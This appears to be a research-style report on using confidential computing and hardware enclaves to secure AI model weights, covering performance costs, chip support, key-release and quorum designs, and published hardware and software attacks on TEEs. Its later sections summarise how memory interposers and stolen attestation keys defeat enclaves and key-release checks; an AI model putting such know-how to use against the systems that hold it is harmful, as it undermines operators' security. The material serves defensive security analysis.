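Nvidia advertises confidential computing at up to 98% of normal performance, but its own results range from 92.5% to 99%. It also measured the time to the first token, which depends on how quickly the model processes the prompt, but left this out of its published results. Asad and Grunseid found the largest slowdown in prompt processing. Yin and Wang measured larger losses in ordinary use, of 13–27% when serving language models on Blackwell hardware, and traced most of this to the connection between the virtual machine and the GPU. Restoring a saved KV cache (the stored results of a model's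 earlier work on a conversation) could take more than twice as long as normal. All of these researchers work for, or with, companies that have a stake in confidential computing, so independent tests would help show how typical the best results are.

Loading the weights is also slower, but it happens only when a model starts. Asad and Grunseid recorded encrypted transfers to a GPU at between 3.5 and 10 gigabytes per second in different tests, compared with 51.6 without encryption. At those rates, eight GPUs loading in parallel would take roughly 13 to 36 seconds to receive a one-terabyte model, instead of two or three. Confidential mode also reserves 700 megabytes of each GPU's memory, which is negligible next to a B200's 183 gigabytes.

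### Beyond one machine

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that enclaves are practical now for smaller models, but that controlling frontier models this way requires protection that covers GPUs, and that most confidential-computing systems still run on CPUs. The tests on Blackwell weaken this objection because they include a 397-billion-parameter model. Eight B200s also have nearly 1.5 terabytes of memory in total, enough for a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter.

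The objection is stronger for services that need more than one machine. Operators normally let a GPU exchange data directly with the network card, but Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this completely. Data has to go from the GPU to its CPU, then to another CPU and then to the second GPU, passing through slow encrypted buffers on the way. Some large services use one group of GPUs to read prompts and another to generate answers, which requires fast transfers between the two. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the overhead of this arrangement, so their 3% figure doesn't apply to it.

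One possible remedy is TDISP, a standard that lets a confidential virtual machine admit a GPU or network card into its protected area, so that the two can exchange encrypted data without the buffers. Nvidia describes Blackwell as the first GPU to support this kind of protected input and output. But Asad and Grunseid found that their system did not yet have the necessary hardware and driver support, and the vendor Tinfoil (2026) notes that other software, such as the Linux kernel, must support it too.

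The other remedy is to enlarge the protected area. Nvidia says its Vera Rubin NVL72 system, which succeeds the Blackwell generation, combines 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and their connections into a single security domain. A model that needs more than eight GPUs could then stay inside one protected rack. Nvidia promises speeds close to those of unencrypted operation, but its product page has no Rubin measurements to support this.

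### Which chips offer this protection?

Nvidia has the longest public record. According to Nvidia's *Confidential Compute*, the company gave selected users early access to confidential computing on the H100 in July 2023 and opened it to everyone in April 2024. A mode for machines with eight Hopper GPUs became generally available in April 2025. Blackwell added encrypted links between up to eight GPUs, and Rubin is the third generation with confidential computing.

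For other makers' chips, elsiejang1 compared public documentation in a post written after December 2025, and concluded that Nvidia's GPUs appeared to be the only accelerators with on-chip confidential computing:

- **AMD Instinct GPUs** can connect to a confidential virtual machine through an encrypted and authenticated link, but have no enclave of their own. This corresponds to the fallback design.
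- **Google's TPUv7** has a built-in root of trust and checks its software at start-up. At a workshop in October 2025, a Google representative confirmed that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing on the chip.
- **Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia** run on AWS's Nitro system, which provides attestation, but the chips themselves lack an equivalent of Nvidia's protection.

The comparison is second-hand, and the makers may have added features since. It also treats the lack of memory encryption as a weakness of the TPU and Trainium, although the same post says the H100 relies on access control instead of encrypting its memory. The more useful distinction is whether a chip can keep the host out of its memory and prove that it does.

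These differences matter because large developers use several kinds of chip. By November 2025, Anthropic was training and running models on Trainium, Inferentia, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, across three cloud providers. OpenAI had announced deals with AMD and Broadcom for chips to use alongside its Nvidia ones from 2026. If a developer serves the same model on all of its hardware, each type of machine receives a complete set of weights, and the key-release policy has to accept each type. The model is then only as secure as the least protected machines, because an attacker can target those.

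A developer could keep its most sensitive models on chips with native protection. This would leave fewer machines to run them, and elsiejang1 expects the rule to become harder to maintain as developers use a wider mix of hardware.

### Training and research need more access

Serving a finished model is the easiest case for an enclave because the weights don't change, the same program runs for long periods, and only the model's answers need to leave it. According to elsiejang1's summary, RAND's requirements for SL4 forbid the approved code from outputting the weights, the key or any intermediate values.

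Training fits these conditions less well. The program changes the weights at every step and has to save copies in case a machine fails. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, also produces new weights that someone has to store and approve. Interpretability research is harder still to confine, because it studies a model's intermediate values to explain how the model reaches its answers, and the SL4 rule keeps those values inside the enclave. Researchers also rewrite their code often, and each new version would need approval under an exact-hash policy.

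Training is slower in confidential mode too. Asad and Grunseid trained two models on eight B200s, using a common 16-bit number format for the first:

- A 41-billion-parameter model took 15.8 seconds per step instead of 13.95, an increase of 13%.
- A 43-billion-parameter model made up of separate expert networks took 2.40 seconds instead of 2.16, an increase of 11%.

The overall training overhead of 10–13% leaves out one of the paper's own results. When the 41-billion-parameter model was trained with 8-bit numbers, which should save time, each step took 24% longer than without confidential mode. The whole increase came from encrypted communication between GPUs. Larger batches and software fixes largely solve the problem of submissions, but GPUs have to keep exchanging data throughout training.

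These tests used a tiny fraction of the hardware that developers use for frontier training. IT-Online's *Nvidid, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (2026) reports that Google has announced clusters of up to 80,000 Rubin GPUs at a single site, and up to 960,000 across several sites. Even a protected rack of 72 GPUs would need to exchange data constantly with more than a thousand other racks in the single-site cluster. Asad and Grunseid didn't test training across machines, so their results can't be used to estimate how much protection would slow training at that scale. Confidential mode also disables the detailed GPU profiling that engineers use to diagnose slow programs, because the profiler could leak protected data.

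The "Weight Enclave" that Thiergart and colleagues propose would support training, fine-tuning and interpretability research as well as inference, so the weights don't have to leave when researchers work on them. But each enclave has to fit inside one building and can't have a direct network link to another enclave. Anyone who needs to move more data than the outbound limit allows has to carry it on encrypted physical media. Training across several sites requires fast, continuous exchanges between them, and the draft lists how to support this as an open question.

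A developer that protects only its public service still has plaintext weights in its training and research systems, so it cannot truthfully say that it has no access to its weights.

### What companies have deployed

Companies often announce confidential computing without making clear whose secrets it protects. For example, Nvidia reports that Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for a user's own device, now uses Nvidia GPUs in confidential mode on Google Cloud. The service is designed mainly to keep users' data private. It shows that confidential GPUs work in a large consumer product, but it isn't evidence that Apple has restricted its own access to the weights.

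Some customers want to run Gemini on machines they control. In April 2026, IT-Online reported that a version for Blackwell GPUs was available in preview. This version hides the customer's prompts and fine-tuning data from whoever operates the machines. According to Nvidia, it also lets Google guard against unauthorised access and tampering.

The clearest examples of weight protection also involve machines outside the developer's buildings. Nvidia says that Dell and SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, use its Blackwell GPUs to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises. It also says that Deepgram and Fortanix keep the weights of voice models encrypted during use. Nvidia is describing its own customers, and it gives little detail about who can release the keys.

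Cloud companies have begun to offer the necessary hardware. Corvex (2026), a small cloud provider, announced in March 2026 that it had put confidential computing into production on eight-GPU B200 systems, with encrypted links and attestation for both CPUs and GPUs. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and nine others as adopting Nvidia's technology. The availability of this option does not mean that any frontier developer uses it to protect model weights.

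Much of the rest is still at the design stage. Nvidia has published a reference architecture for developers that want to run proprietary models on customers' machines, and it markets a "confidential bare metal" option that lets an AI developer control dedicated servers while denying access to the company that supplies them. elsiejang1 cites two statements of intent from May 2024: OpenAI called for extending trusted computing to accelerators, and Google DeepMind listed TPUs with confidential computing as part of its highest security level.

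No frontier developer claims in these announcements to run its main public service entirely on attested accelerators, or to have trained a frontier model inside enclaves, though one might do either without publicising it. Specialists still regard much of the work as unfinished. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on consultations with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. It ranks deploying confidential computing for weights, code and data as the fourth most important priority in AI security, and building a tamper-proof hardware module for weights as the eighth.

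The deployments whose descriptions mention weights keep them from customers, cloud hosts and machine operators. The developer still controls the model, so these deployments provide no evidence that the developer would be unable to hand over the weights.

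## Can a developer lock itself out of its own model?

Even if outsiders can't reach the weights, some people at the developer can still edit a policy, sign new software or find an old copy. A developer would have to give up those powers to lock itself out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic raised this possibility briefly in their 2025 paper. They wrote that for models dangerous enough to need SL4 or above, the owner may want to keep the weights confidential from the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, so that even the owner has no direct access to them. Their concern was theft, and they didn't discuss government orders.

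### Starting without a readable copy

Their two routes, mentioned earlier, are to train on ordinary but well-guarded machines and then destroy the plaintext, or to train inside a TEE.

Training normally and then destroying the unencrypted weights is cheaper, because training runs at full speed and researchers can work as usual until the model is finished. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "best-effort". But the developer has to find every copy. A training run saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights that let it resume after a failure, and a late checkpoint is nearly as good as the finished model. Other copies may be in backups, on test machines, or with a team that studies the model. Even a log of every deletion can't prove that nobody kept a copy. The developer could also still comply with any demand that arrived before the deletion.

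In the TEE route, the enclave generates the random starting weights and the encryption key, and encrypts every checkpoint before releasing it. If the enclave works, no readable copy ever exists outside it, and the developer can support that claim with attestation records. This route has greater drawbacks. Asad and Grunseid's tests on one machine suggest that training would usually slow by 10–13%, but nobody has published figures for thousands of machines. Researchers would also lose direct access to the weights.

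A developer locked out of its model still has its training code, its data and the staff who know how to use them. It could train a similar model without a lock for roughly the price of the first. The lock therefore protects only one set of weights, and it helps the developer resist a demand for access only while retraining is too slow or too expensive to be a practical way to comply.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a way for participants who don't trust one another to train a model together over a network without any of them getting a complete copy. Each participant holds one section of the model. At intervals, the system applies random, reversible transformations to the weights where the sections meet, so sections saved before and after a transformation no longer fit together. According to the paper, training the mismatched sections to work together again would take about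 as much computation as training the model from scratch. But a developer that ran all the machines could collect every section at the same moment, so the method would lock it out only if independent parties ran some of them.

### Reading: a key that nobody can take out

A developer can give up the power to read its model's weights only if the key that decrypts them never leaves protected hardware in usable form and no administrator can override the rule for releasing it. Cloud companies already sell most of the parts. Microsoft's Azure key services release a key only if the customer created it with a key-release policy, and then only to the enclaves specified in that policy. According to Microsoft's *az keyvault key*, the reference page for a command-line tool, customers can change such a policy by default but can also mark it immutable, which prevents anyone from changing it later.

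An immutable policy stops an administrator from changing the rule for decrypting the weights. To lock itself out, the developer would also have to list exact software hashes in the policy or destroy the signing key. If the policy accepts any software signed with that key, whoever holds the key can sign new software that decrypts the weights.

Where the key was created also matters. Microsoft advises customers who want a portable key to create it in another HSM and import it, but the original may then survive elsewhere. Microsoft's *Validate Azure Key Vault Managed HSM keys with key attestation* describes how to get cryptographic proof that an HSM generated a key and that the key has stayed inside certified hardware. In envelope encryption, this proof covers only the wrapping key. Whoever encrypted the weights could have kept the data key, so the enclave would also have to do the encrypting.

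The developer also has to trust the company that runs the key service, because that company's software enforces the immutable setting. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that cloud services have a control plane, a set of administration interfaces. Operators who can't log in to a machine may still be able to use these interfaces to duplicate a service or change its security policy. *CryptoTensors* (2025) presents an encrypted format for weights that protects confidentiality and integrity, but it still assumes a trustworthy key service and leaves the protection of that service out of scope.

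### Changing: signatures, training code and old versions

A developer that can't read its weights might still be able to change the model people use. It could substitute another model, or run a fine-tuning program inside the enclave.

To prevent substitution, the loader computes a hash of the weights and runs them only if the hash carries a valid signature. Whoever holds the signing key can approve altered weights, so a developer that wants to bind itself must share control of that key or destroy it after the last signature. A stricter option is to write the approved hash into the loader's code. Different weights would then need a different loader with a different measurement, and the KMS would not release the key to it. The check also has to cover the small add-on files of extra weights that developers often use for fine-tuning, because these can alter a model's behaviour without changing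 the main file.

If the developer wants to keep improving the model, the enclave needs a training program too. Thiergart and colleagues would admit only signed and tested code to a Weight Enclave and ban interactive coding there, so nobody could type new commands on a machine that holds the weights. The AI chips would check signatures, even on the small programs that carry out each step of a calculation.

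Even with these checks, someone could combine permitted steps into a sequence that leaks data. The draft calls this a composition attack and suggests two defences. Firmware (the chip's built-in software) could allow only an approved order of steps, or engineers could merge the steps into larger units and verify that these don't leak. The draft leaves open whether such methods are feasible for training and interpretability research.

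What a model learns depends on its training data as well as the training code, so approving the code isn't enough. A developer could give an approved program thousands of examples of the model obeying requests that it now refuses. The draft requires screening of external data for poisoned content, which protects against outsiders but doesn't limit the developer's own choice of data. To bind the developer, the approval would have to cover hashes of the dataset and training settings, and somebody would have to judge what the data would teach the model. Reviewers would probably notice an attempt to remove all refusals, but a secret loyalty spread thinly across the data would be much harder to spot.

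Old versions are another problem, because their signatures remain valid. Suppose version 7 of a model was trained to refuse dangerous requests, but version 6 was not. Someone who can load version 6 gets a less restricted model without altering anything. The usual defence is a counter that can only go up, stored in tamper-resistant hardware. Once the counter reaches 7, the loader refuses any lower version. The same method can block old enclave software with known flaws.

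The counter has to survive restarts, so it belongs in an HSM or similar device if the enclave has no permanent storage. If version 7 turns out to be faulty, the developer can return to version 6 only by signing it again as version 8, which is impossible if the signing key no longer exists.

The chip maker may also keep some control. Under the draft from Thiergart and colleagues, AI chips accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, even if an attacker controls the host computer. This stops intruders and the developer from changing the firmware, but the manufacturer still can. The draft warns that modified firmware could disable memory isolation, attestation and encrypted data paths. A developer could write a key-release policy that accepts only one firmware version, but the chips would then lose access to the key after every firmware update, including those that fix security flaws.

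### Copying: device-bound keys and slow connections

An encrypted copy is useless to someone who can't get the key, so one way to control copying is to tie the key to particular chips. In the same draft, each AI chip has an identity key fixed into it during manufacture and a separate key store that the host computer can't reach. A developer could wrap the data key separately for each approved chip, so that a copy of the file would not run on any other chip. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025) proposes using the same principle for licensing, so that a customer could not move purchased weights to another device. Vinjam and Narukulla are independent researchers, and one of them has patent applications pending on parts of the wider design.

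Chips fail and developers buy new ones, so someone must be able to add devices to the approved list. That person could also add a government's machine. Adding devices therefore needs the same protection as editing the key-release policy.

Limits on outgoing data address a different danger, which is that plaintext weights leak from an enclave while it is running. The time needed to send out a model is:

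time in seconds = size in bytes × 8 ÷ connection speed in bits per second

A one-terabyte model (8 trillion bits) would take about 2.2 hours to send at 1 gigabit per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. Thiergart and colleagues don't yet propose a number for their hardware limit. Their approach assumes that the weights are much larger than the results that have to leave the enclave. To keep the results small, they suggest processing them inside the enclave, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer.

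The limit has to apply to a service's total output, because a strict limit on each connection may still be weak across the whole service. If a token takes up about four bytes, 1 megabit per second carries around 31,000 tokens per second. A service that needed 100 such connections could leak the whole one-terabyte model in about 22 hours. Compression would make theft faster. Vinjam and Narukulla cite a method that reduces weights to 3 or 4 bits per number with negligible loss of quality. At 4 bits, the model would shrink by half and take about 46 days to send at 1 megabit per second.

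These limits help against thieves because a long transfer gives the defender time to notice and stop it. They constrain the owner much less, because the owner could replace the limiting device with a faster one. Even if somebody else controlled the device, a government could wait 93 days for the transfer to finish.

### Quorum control

A developer may want to keep some of these powers without letting any one person use them alone. Quorum control does this by requiring approval from at least k of n key holders. Thiergart and colleagues recommend two-person approval for sensitive operations on the most capable models and their keys. For operations on weights, they recommend that at least one of the two come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff.

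One way to enforce a quorum is to split the key itself, using a method called Shamir's secret sharing. Suppose the secret is 5 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The developer picks a random number, here 3, and uses it as the slope of a line:

f(x) = 5 + 3x (modulo 17)

"Modulo 17" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. The three people receive the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. The secret is the value at x = 0.

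Any two shares are enough to redraw the line. The holders of 8 and 14 see the value rise by 6 over two steps, so the slope is 3 and the value one step before 8 is 5. The holders of 8 and 11, or of 11 and 14, get the same answer.

One share alone reveals nothing about the secret. The person with 8 knows the line passes through 8 at x = 1, but every possible secret from 0 to 16 fits some line through that point. For example, the secret could be 0 if the slope is 8, or 6 if the slope is 2. Real systems use far larger numbers. To require k people instead of two, they replace the line with a polynomial curve of degree k − 1, which takes k points to determine.

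Secret sharing has a weakness when the key is used. Some machine has to combine the shares, and whoever controls that machine gets the complete key. They can then decrypt the weights again without asking the other holders.

A hardware security module (HSM) can require several people to approve an action without showing any of them the key to the weights. The complete key stays in the device, and each person has a separate signing key. They sign a request for one specific action, such as releasing the data key to an enclave with a certain hash. The HSM carries out the action if the request has at least the required number of valid signatures, k. Their approval doesn't extend to any other enclave.

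Some commercial products use a quorum only for recovery. Microsoft's *Security domain in Managed HSM overview* describes an encrypted file, the security domain, that a customer needs to rebuild a lost HSM. The customer supplies at least three public keys and chooses how many of the matching private keys are needed to unlock the file. Microsoft says it can't recover the file. It recommends a quorum of at least three people, although its example requires only two of four. The customer also needs a recent full backup to rebuild the HSM, according to Microsoft's recovery guide.

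Everyday use of a key depends on the permissions of individual accounts. A company could therefore truthfully say that its HSM has a three-person quorum even if one administrator can use the key to decrypt the weights.

When unlocking the weights requires k of n holders, anyone who can persuade, bribe or coerce k of them can unlock the weights. Controlling n − k + 1 holders is enough to prevent this, because fewer than k remain.

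| Rule | Holders needed to unlock | Holders needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 of 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

The number of holders needed to unlock the weights and the number needed to block unlocking always add up to n + 1, where n is the total number of holders. With a fixed number of holders, a developer that makes unlocking harder therefore makes blocking easier. Making both harder requires more holders, and they must be independent, because five employees who answer to the same chief executive may count as one holder.

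A single outside key holder has the strongest blocking power. Microsoft lets customers keep a key in their own hardware outside Azure, and whoever controls that hardware can disconnect it and halt all operations that rely on the key. If the key protected model weights, disconnecting the hardware would prevent new enclaves from starting, though enclaves that already had the data key could keep running.

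The protection a quorum provides also depends on who can change its rules. An administrator who can add holders, replace them or reduce k, the number of holders required, from three to one effectively controls the key.

### Three configurations and what they cost

The possible arrangements fall into three broad configurations:

- **Administrator-controlled:** one authorised person or account can change the key-release policy, approve new software or recover the key.
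- **Quorum-controlled:** each of these actions needs approval from k of n holders, and so does any change to the quorum rule itself.
- **Sealed with no update path:** the approved software, weights and devices are fixed, and nobody has a key or permission that could change them.

In all three configurations, customers can still use the model through the approved software. The table compares what the developer loses in each one when something goes wrong.

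| | Administrator-controlled | Quorum-controlled | Sealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs | Immediate | Delayed until k holders approve | Only with devices approved in advance |
| Backups | Easy to make and restore, but one person can expose them | Encrypted copies, with recovery keys held in separate places | Encrypted copies that only surviving approved devices can open |
| Lost keys | An administrator can restore them | Recoverable while k holders still have their keys | The model is lost for good |
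| Safety fixes | Immediate | Delayed until k holders approve | Impossible without replacing the model |

Administrator control is the cheapest option to run, and it lets an administrator fix a dangerous flaw within minutes. Because the administrator can open the weights just as quickly, the developer remains fully able to comply with a demand for access.

Quorum control adds regular work as well as delay. Microsoft advises customers to store recovery keys offline, in safes at separate locations, and to review the arrangement at least once a quarter and whenever a holder leaves. Storing keys this way makes it slow to assemble a quorum in an emergency. The NIST text that Thiergart and colleagues build on warns organisations to consider the risk of delay where public safety may require an immediate response. A developer can reduce this risk by setting different thresholds for different actions,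 so that one person can switch the model off but three must agree to install new software.

A sealed system resists compelled access most strongly but has the most serious drawbacks. If researchers find a flaw in its software, the developer can't install a fix, and an attacker who obtains the encrypted weights and an approved device can keep exploiting the flaw. If the model itself behaves dangerously, the developer can't retrain it. In both cases, the developer can only shut the system down, destroy its keys and train a new model.

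A sealed system also has no way to recover from a suspected key leak. Microsoft tells customers to treat a lost security domain as compromised, decrypt all their data with the existing keys, and set up a new HSM, because they can't transfer keys to an HSM with a different security domain. In a sealed system, nobody has the authority to decrypt the weights. The developer can install spare HSMs before sealing, but it can't add more afterwards.

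### Apple's destroyed cards

Apple has sealed a system of this kind, though for a much simpler task. According to Apple's *Escrow security for iCloud Keychain*, clusters of HSMs protect the records that let users recover their saved passwords. Users have to prove they know a security code, which the device never sends to Apple. Each HSM in the cluster separately checks that the user hasn't made too many attempts, and the cluster releases the record only if a majority agree. The cluster destroys the record after the tenth failed attempt.

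The HSMs' firmware contains these rules. Administrators needed special access cards to change it, and Apple says it has destroyed the cards. The cluster deletes its private key if anyone tries to alter the firmware or reach the key. Apple therefore gave up its ability to raise the limit of ten attempts and guess a user's code if ordered to.

CircleID (2016) reports that Apple put the cards through a blender, and considers what would have happened if Apple had kept them, perhaps with one copy in the safe of Tim Cook, its chief executive, and another in that of James Comey, then director of the FBI. Apple could then have changed the rules, and a court or an intruder could have tried to obtain the cards.

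The Apple precedent shows that a large company can give up administrative control of a service it still runs, though the evidence is Apple's own account, and outsiders can't confirm that no administrative access card survives. Apple could also recover from a failure more easily than an AI developer could. If a cluster deletes its key, Apple notifies the affected users, and they can enrol again. A developer that lost the only key to its weights would have to train the model again.

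The HSMs also do a small, fixed job, while the software that runs a frontier model is large and changes often. A developer could use Apple's method only for the HSMs, sealing the firmware that counts approvals, and let a quorum of k holders approve new versions of the software that runs the model. No administrator could then lower the number of approvals required, and the holders could still install a safety fix. But k holders who agreed, or gave in to pressure, could also approve a program that copies out the weights.

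## How can these protections be broken?

Sealing a system or requiring a quorum works only if the enclave keeps the weights and keys secret. Researchers have broken enclaves many times, and *SGX.fail* reports demonstrated hardware attacks against nearly every kind of TEE in use. Some of the attacks below require opening the server, while others need only control of its software or an administrator's account. An attacker may also look for the weights outside the enclave.

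### Tampering with a server's memory

A server's processor keeps most of its working data in memory modules, which are removable circuit boards. Current servers use DDR4 memory or the newer DDR5. Anyone who opens the server can reach the modules, so a processor in confidential mode encrypts the data it sends to them. Between December 2024 and October 2025, academic researchers published four attacks that got around this encryption with cheap equipment.

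| Attack | Hardware | What the researchers obtained | Equipment cost | Vendors' reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD SEV-SNP | Access to protected memory | $10 | Fixes released |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Access to protected memory | Under €50 | Intel: out of scope; AMD: no fix planned for physical aliasing |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | An attestation key | Under $1,000 | Intel: out of scope |
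| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from a program in an AMD virtual machine | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD: out of scope |

The BadRAM attack changes what a memory module reports about itself. MiTAC Computing, a server maker, told customers that this could make the module appear larger than it is, which might let an attacker overwrite physical memory. Two addresses that the processor treats as separate then lead to the same memory location, so an attacker can use one to reach data protected at the other. This effect is called aliasing. The equipment costs $10, according to SecurityWeek. Intel and AMD have since released software fixes, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose researchers worked on both BadRAM and Battering RAM.

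Battering RAM creates the same kind of aliasing with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and the memory. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a cheap DDR4 interposer that evades the start-up check for aliases, so checking at start-up isn't enough. KU Leuven says the attack leaves no trace.

WireTap and TEE.fail use an interposer to observe memory traffic without changing it. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built the WireTap device from second-hand electronics. Their follow-up extended the method to DDR5 and to Intel TDX. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, while they built theirs for under $1,000 with tweezers and simple soldering irons.

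The attack is also quick, taking three minutes according to Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) and about 15 according to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Schneier notes that the attacker must compromise the operating system's kernel as well as install the device. That would be an obstacle for a cleaner or a visiting technician, but not for a cloud host, which already controls the kernel.

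### Why the encryption leaves an opening

Memory encryption in current servers is deterministic, which means that the same inputs always produce the same result:

encrypted data = Encrypt(key, address, data)

According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), if the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted result is the same unless the key has changed in between. AES-GCM, which developers can use to encrypt stored weights, avoids this by using a new nonce each time.

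An eavesdropper can exploit the repetition without breaking the cipher. If a program stores either "yes" or "no" at a certain address, someone who learns what an encrypted "yes" looks like there will recognise it whenever it reappears. Secret keys are vulnerable in a similar way, because signing software often processes a key in small pieces and uses each piece to choose an entry from a table. Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel attestation key from a single signing operation by recognising the encrypted entries.

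The processor also doesn't check that data is fresh. An attacker who can redirect memory traffic can put old encrypted data back at its original address, and the processor will accept it as current. The WireTap researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that their attack and Battering RAM both exploit deterministic encryption, but that WireTap mainly breaches confidentiality while Battering RAM mostly breaches integrity.

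Intel's earlier version of SGX for personal computers resisted these attacks by including a value that changed with every write. *TEE Anchor* reports that Intel discontinued it partly for performance reasons. Chuang and colleagues explain that the newer design aimed to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte. The older design could not have held a one-terabyte model, so the weakness comes partly from the need to protect large workloads.

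Existing processors can't be repaired. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that updating the microcode, the processor's built-in instructions, could not change the memory-encryption engine. In September 2026, *TEE Anchor* still described waiting for a robust hardware fix as unrealistic.

These methods are better suited to stealing keys than weights. They work best on data with few possible values, and a 32-byte data key is a much smaller target than a terabyte of weights. The GPU's own memory is also harder to tap, because it sits inside the same package as the chip. But Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that extracted model weights by observing encrypted data.

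### What a stolen attestation key can do

An attacker with a stolen attestation key can make an unprotected machine look like an enclave. The WireTap researchers said that a hacker could "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while running code without protection. The key stolen in TEE.fail came from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. According to the forum post, the researchers then signed a report containing nonsensical measurements, and it still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

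An attacker with a stolen key can defeat the key-release procedure for model weights by signing an attestation document that contains the approved measurements and the attacker's own public key. The KMS would accept the document and encrypt the data key with that public key. The attacker would then need only a copy of the encrypted weights to decrypt them.

The attacker may not have to touch any of the developer's machines. If the policy accepts every genuine processor of a given type, a key from a second-hand server works as well as one from the developer's data centre. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only particular processors known to be in secure places, or checking that the hardware belongs to a trusted cloud. A developer that wraps its data key separately for each approved chip gets similar protection, because an attacker would then have to tamper with an approved machine.

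TEE.fail also affected Nvidia's confidential computing, but differently. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine GPU attestation from another computer as their own, then ran AI software without any TEE protection while passing the checks. The virtual machine is supposed to verify the GPU, so an attacker who can fake the virtual machine's attestation can also relay a GPU's report from elsewhere. To stop this, a verifier needs reliable evidence that the processor and the GPU are in the same machine. Chuang and colleagues do not describe extracting a key from an Nvidia GPU, although Schneier quotes a report that the attack defeats protections from all three chip makers.

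### Why chip makers exclude physical attacks

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that this type of physical attack is out of scope. The notice covers fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and says the company plans no mitigations. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer to a report from KU Leuven and other universities.

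A vendor's threat model lists the attackers its product should withstand. Chuang and colleagues explain that chip makers designed server TEEs for data centres and rely on the operator to keep intruders away from the machines. Relying on the operator is reasonable when a bank rents servers from a cloud company it trusts to guard the building, but less so when the enclave is meant to protect weights from the operator, as it is for many buyers.

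Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret SL4 and SL5 on RAND's scale as requiring the TEE itself to protect against physical attacks. Intel and AMD say their affected processors don't do this. A developer can add guards, cameras and locked cages, but it is then relying on people and buildings for protection that the chip was supposed to provide.

AMD sometimes fixes problems outside its threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a physical attack that could let someone run their own code on the security processor in AMD's server chips. In December 2025, AMD released mitigations for several generations of those chips as an extra layer of defence. Firmware is easier to update than an encryption engine, so vendors may be more willing to fix faults in software than in hardware.

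*TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation vouch for its machines, in addition to the chip maker's attestation. This would help to reject servers in unknown hands. But the organisation could then also let an attacker in, by vouching for a machine that someone has tampered with. KU Leuven says that attackers might reach a server inside a data centre through maintenance staff or large-scale government surveillance.

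A developer that owns its servers also has physical access to them. If a $1,000 device can extract the key from those servers, the developer has not fully locked itself out, even if it has destroyed every administrator's password.

### Attacks through software

A malicious cloud host, or an intruder who has taken over its systems, can sometimes break these protections without opening the server. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, an attack on AMD's EPYC server processors that researchers presented in a paper for the USENIX Security conference in 2026. It exploits how Infinity Fabric, which connects parts of the processor, sets up memory routes when the machine starts. The host can then read and write the memory of a protected virtual machine and forge its attestation reports. The researchers reported a 100% success rate, with no physical access and no code running inside the victim's machine.

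SEV-SNP is supposed to stop exactly this attacker. On an affected machine serving a model, the host could look for the data key in the virtual machine's memory or copy the weights as they passed through.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, from May 2026, describes the theft of an AMD chip's secret seed, from which the chip derives the keys that sign its attestation reports. The researchers used software to run their own code on the security processor of EPYC Milan, an older generation, and then exploited faulty access controls to read the seed. AMD chips derive a different key for each firmware version so that a patched chip can prove it is patched, but anyone with the seed can calculate the keys for later versions too. A key-release policy that requires the latest firmware therefore can't exclude a chip whose seed has leaked, and the developer has to remove that chip from the approved list.

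Other faults are easier to repair. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* describes an undocumented setting that an attacker with administrator rights could change, which could corrupt the record a protected virtual machine uses to keep its place in a program. AMD released mitigations. For a fault like this, a key-release policy should require the corrected version, because otherwise an attacker can use a machine that hasn't been updated.

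Side channels are harder to close because they exploit the normal operation of a processor. AMD's *TDXRay* discusses research that used software on the host to trace which parts of memory an Intel TDX virtual machine was using. The observer can't see the data itself, but can still learn a key if the software reads from different places depending on the key's value. AMD considered the methods known and outside its threat model. It advised developers to use constant-time algorithms, whose timing and memory accesses don't depend on secret data.

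AMD gave a similar reply about *SNPeek*, a toolkit for studying leaks from AMD machines. It pointed to new features in its Zen 5 processors, including one that hides encrypted memory from the host's software. That feature doesn't hide the data from an interposer, so Chuang and colleagues could still extract signing keys from a protected Zen 5 machine. The program they attacked was also constant-time. A defence against software attacks may therefore be useless against someone with access to the hardware.

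Patterns of memory use probably reveal less about weights than about keys, because a model generally reads its weights in a fixed order, whatever their values. The software that unwraps the data key is the more attractive target, but it is small enough for engineers to write carefully.

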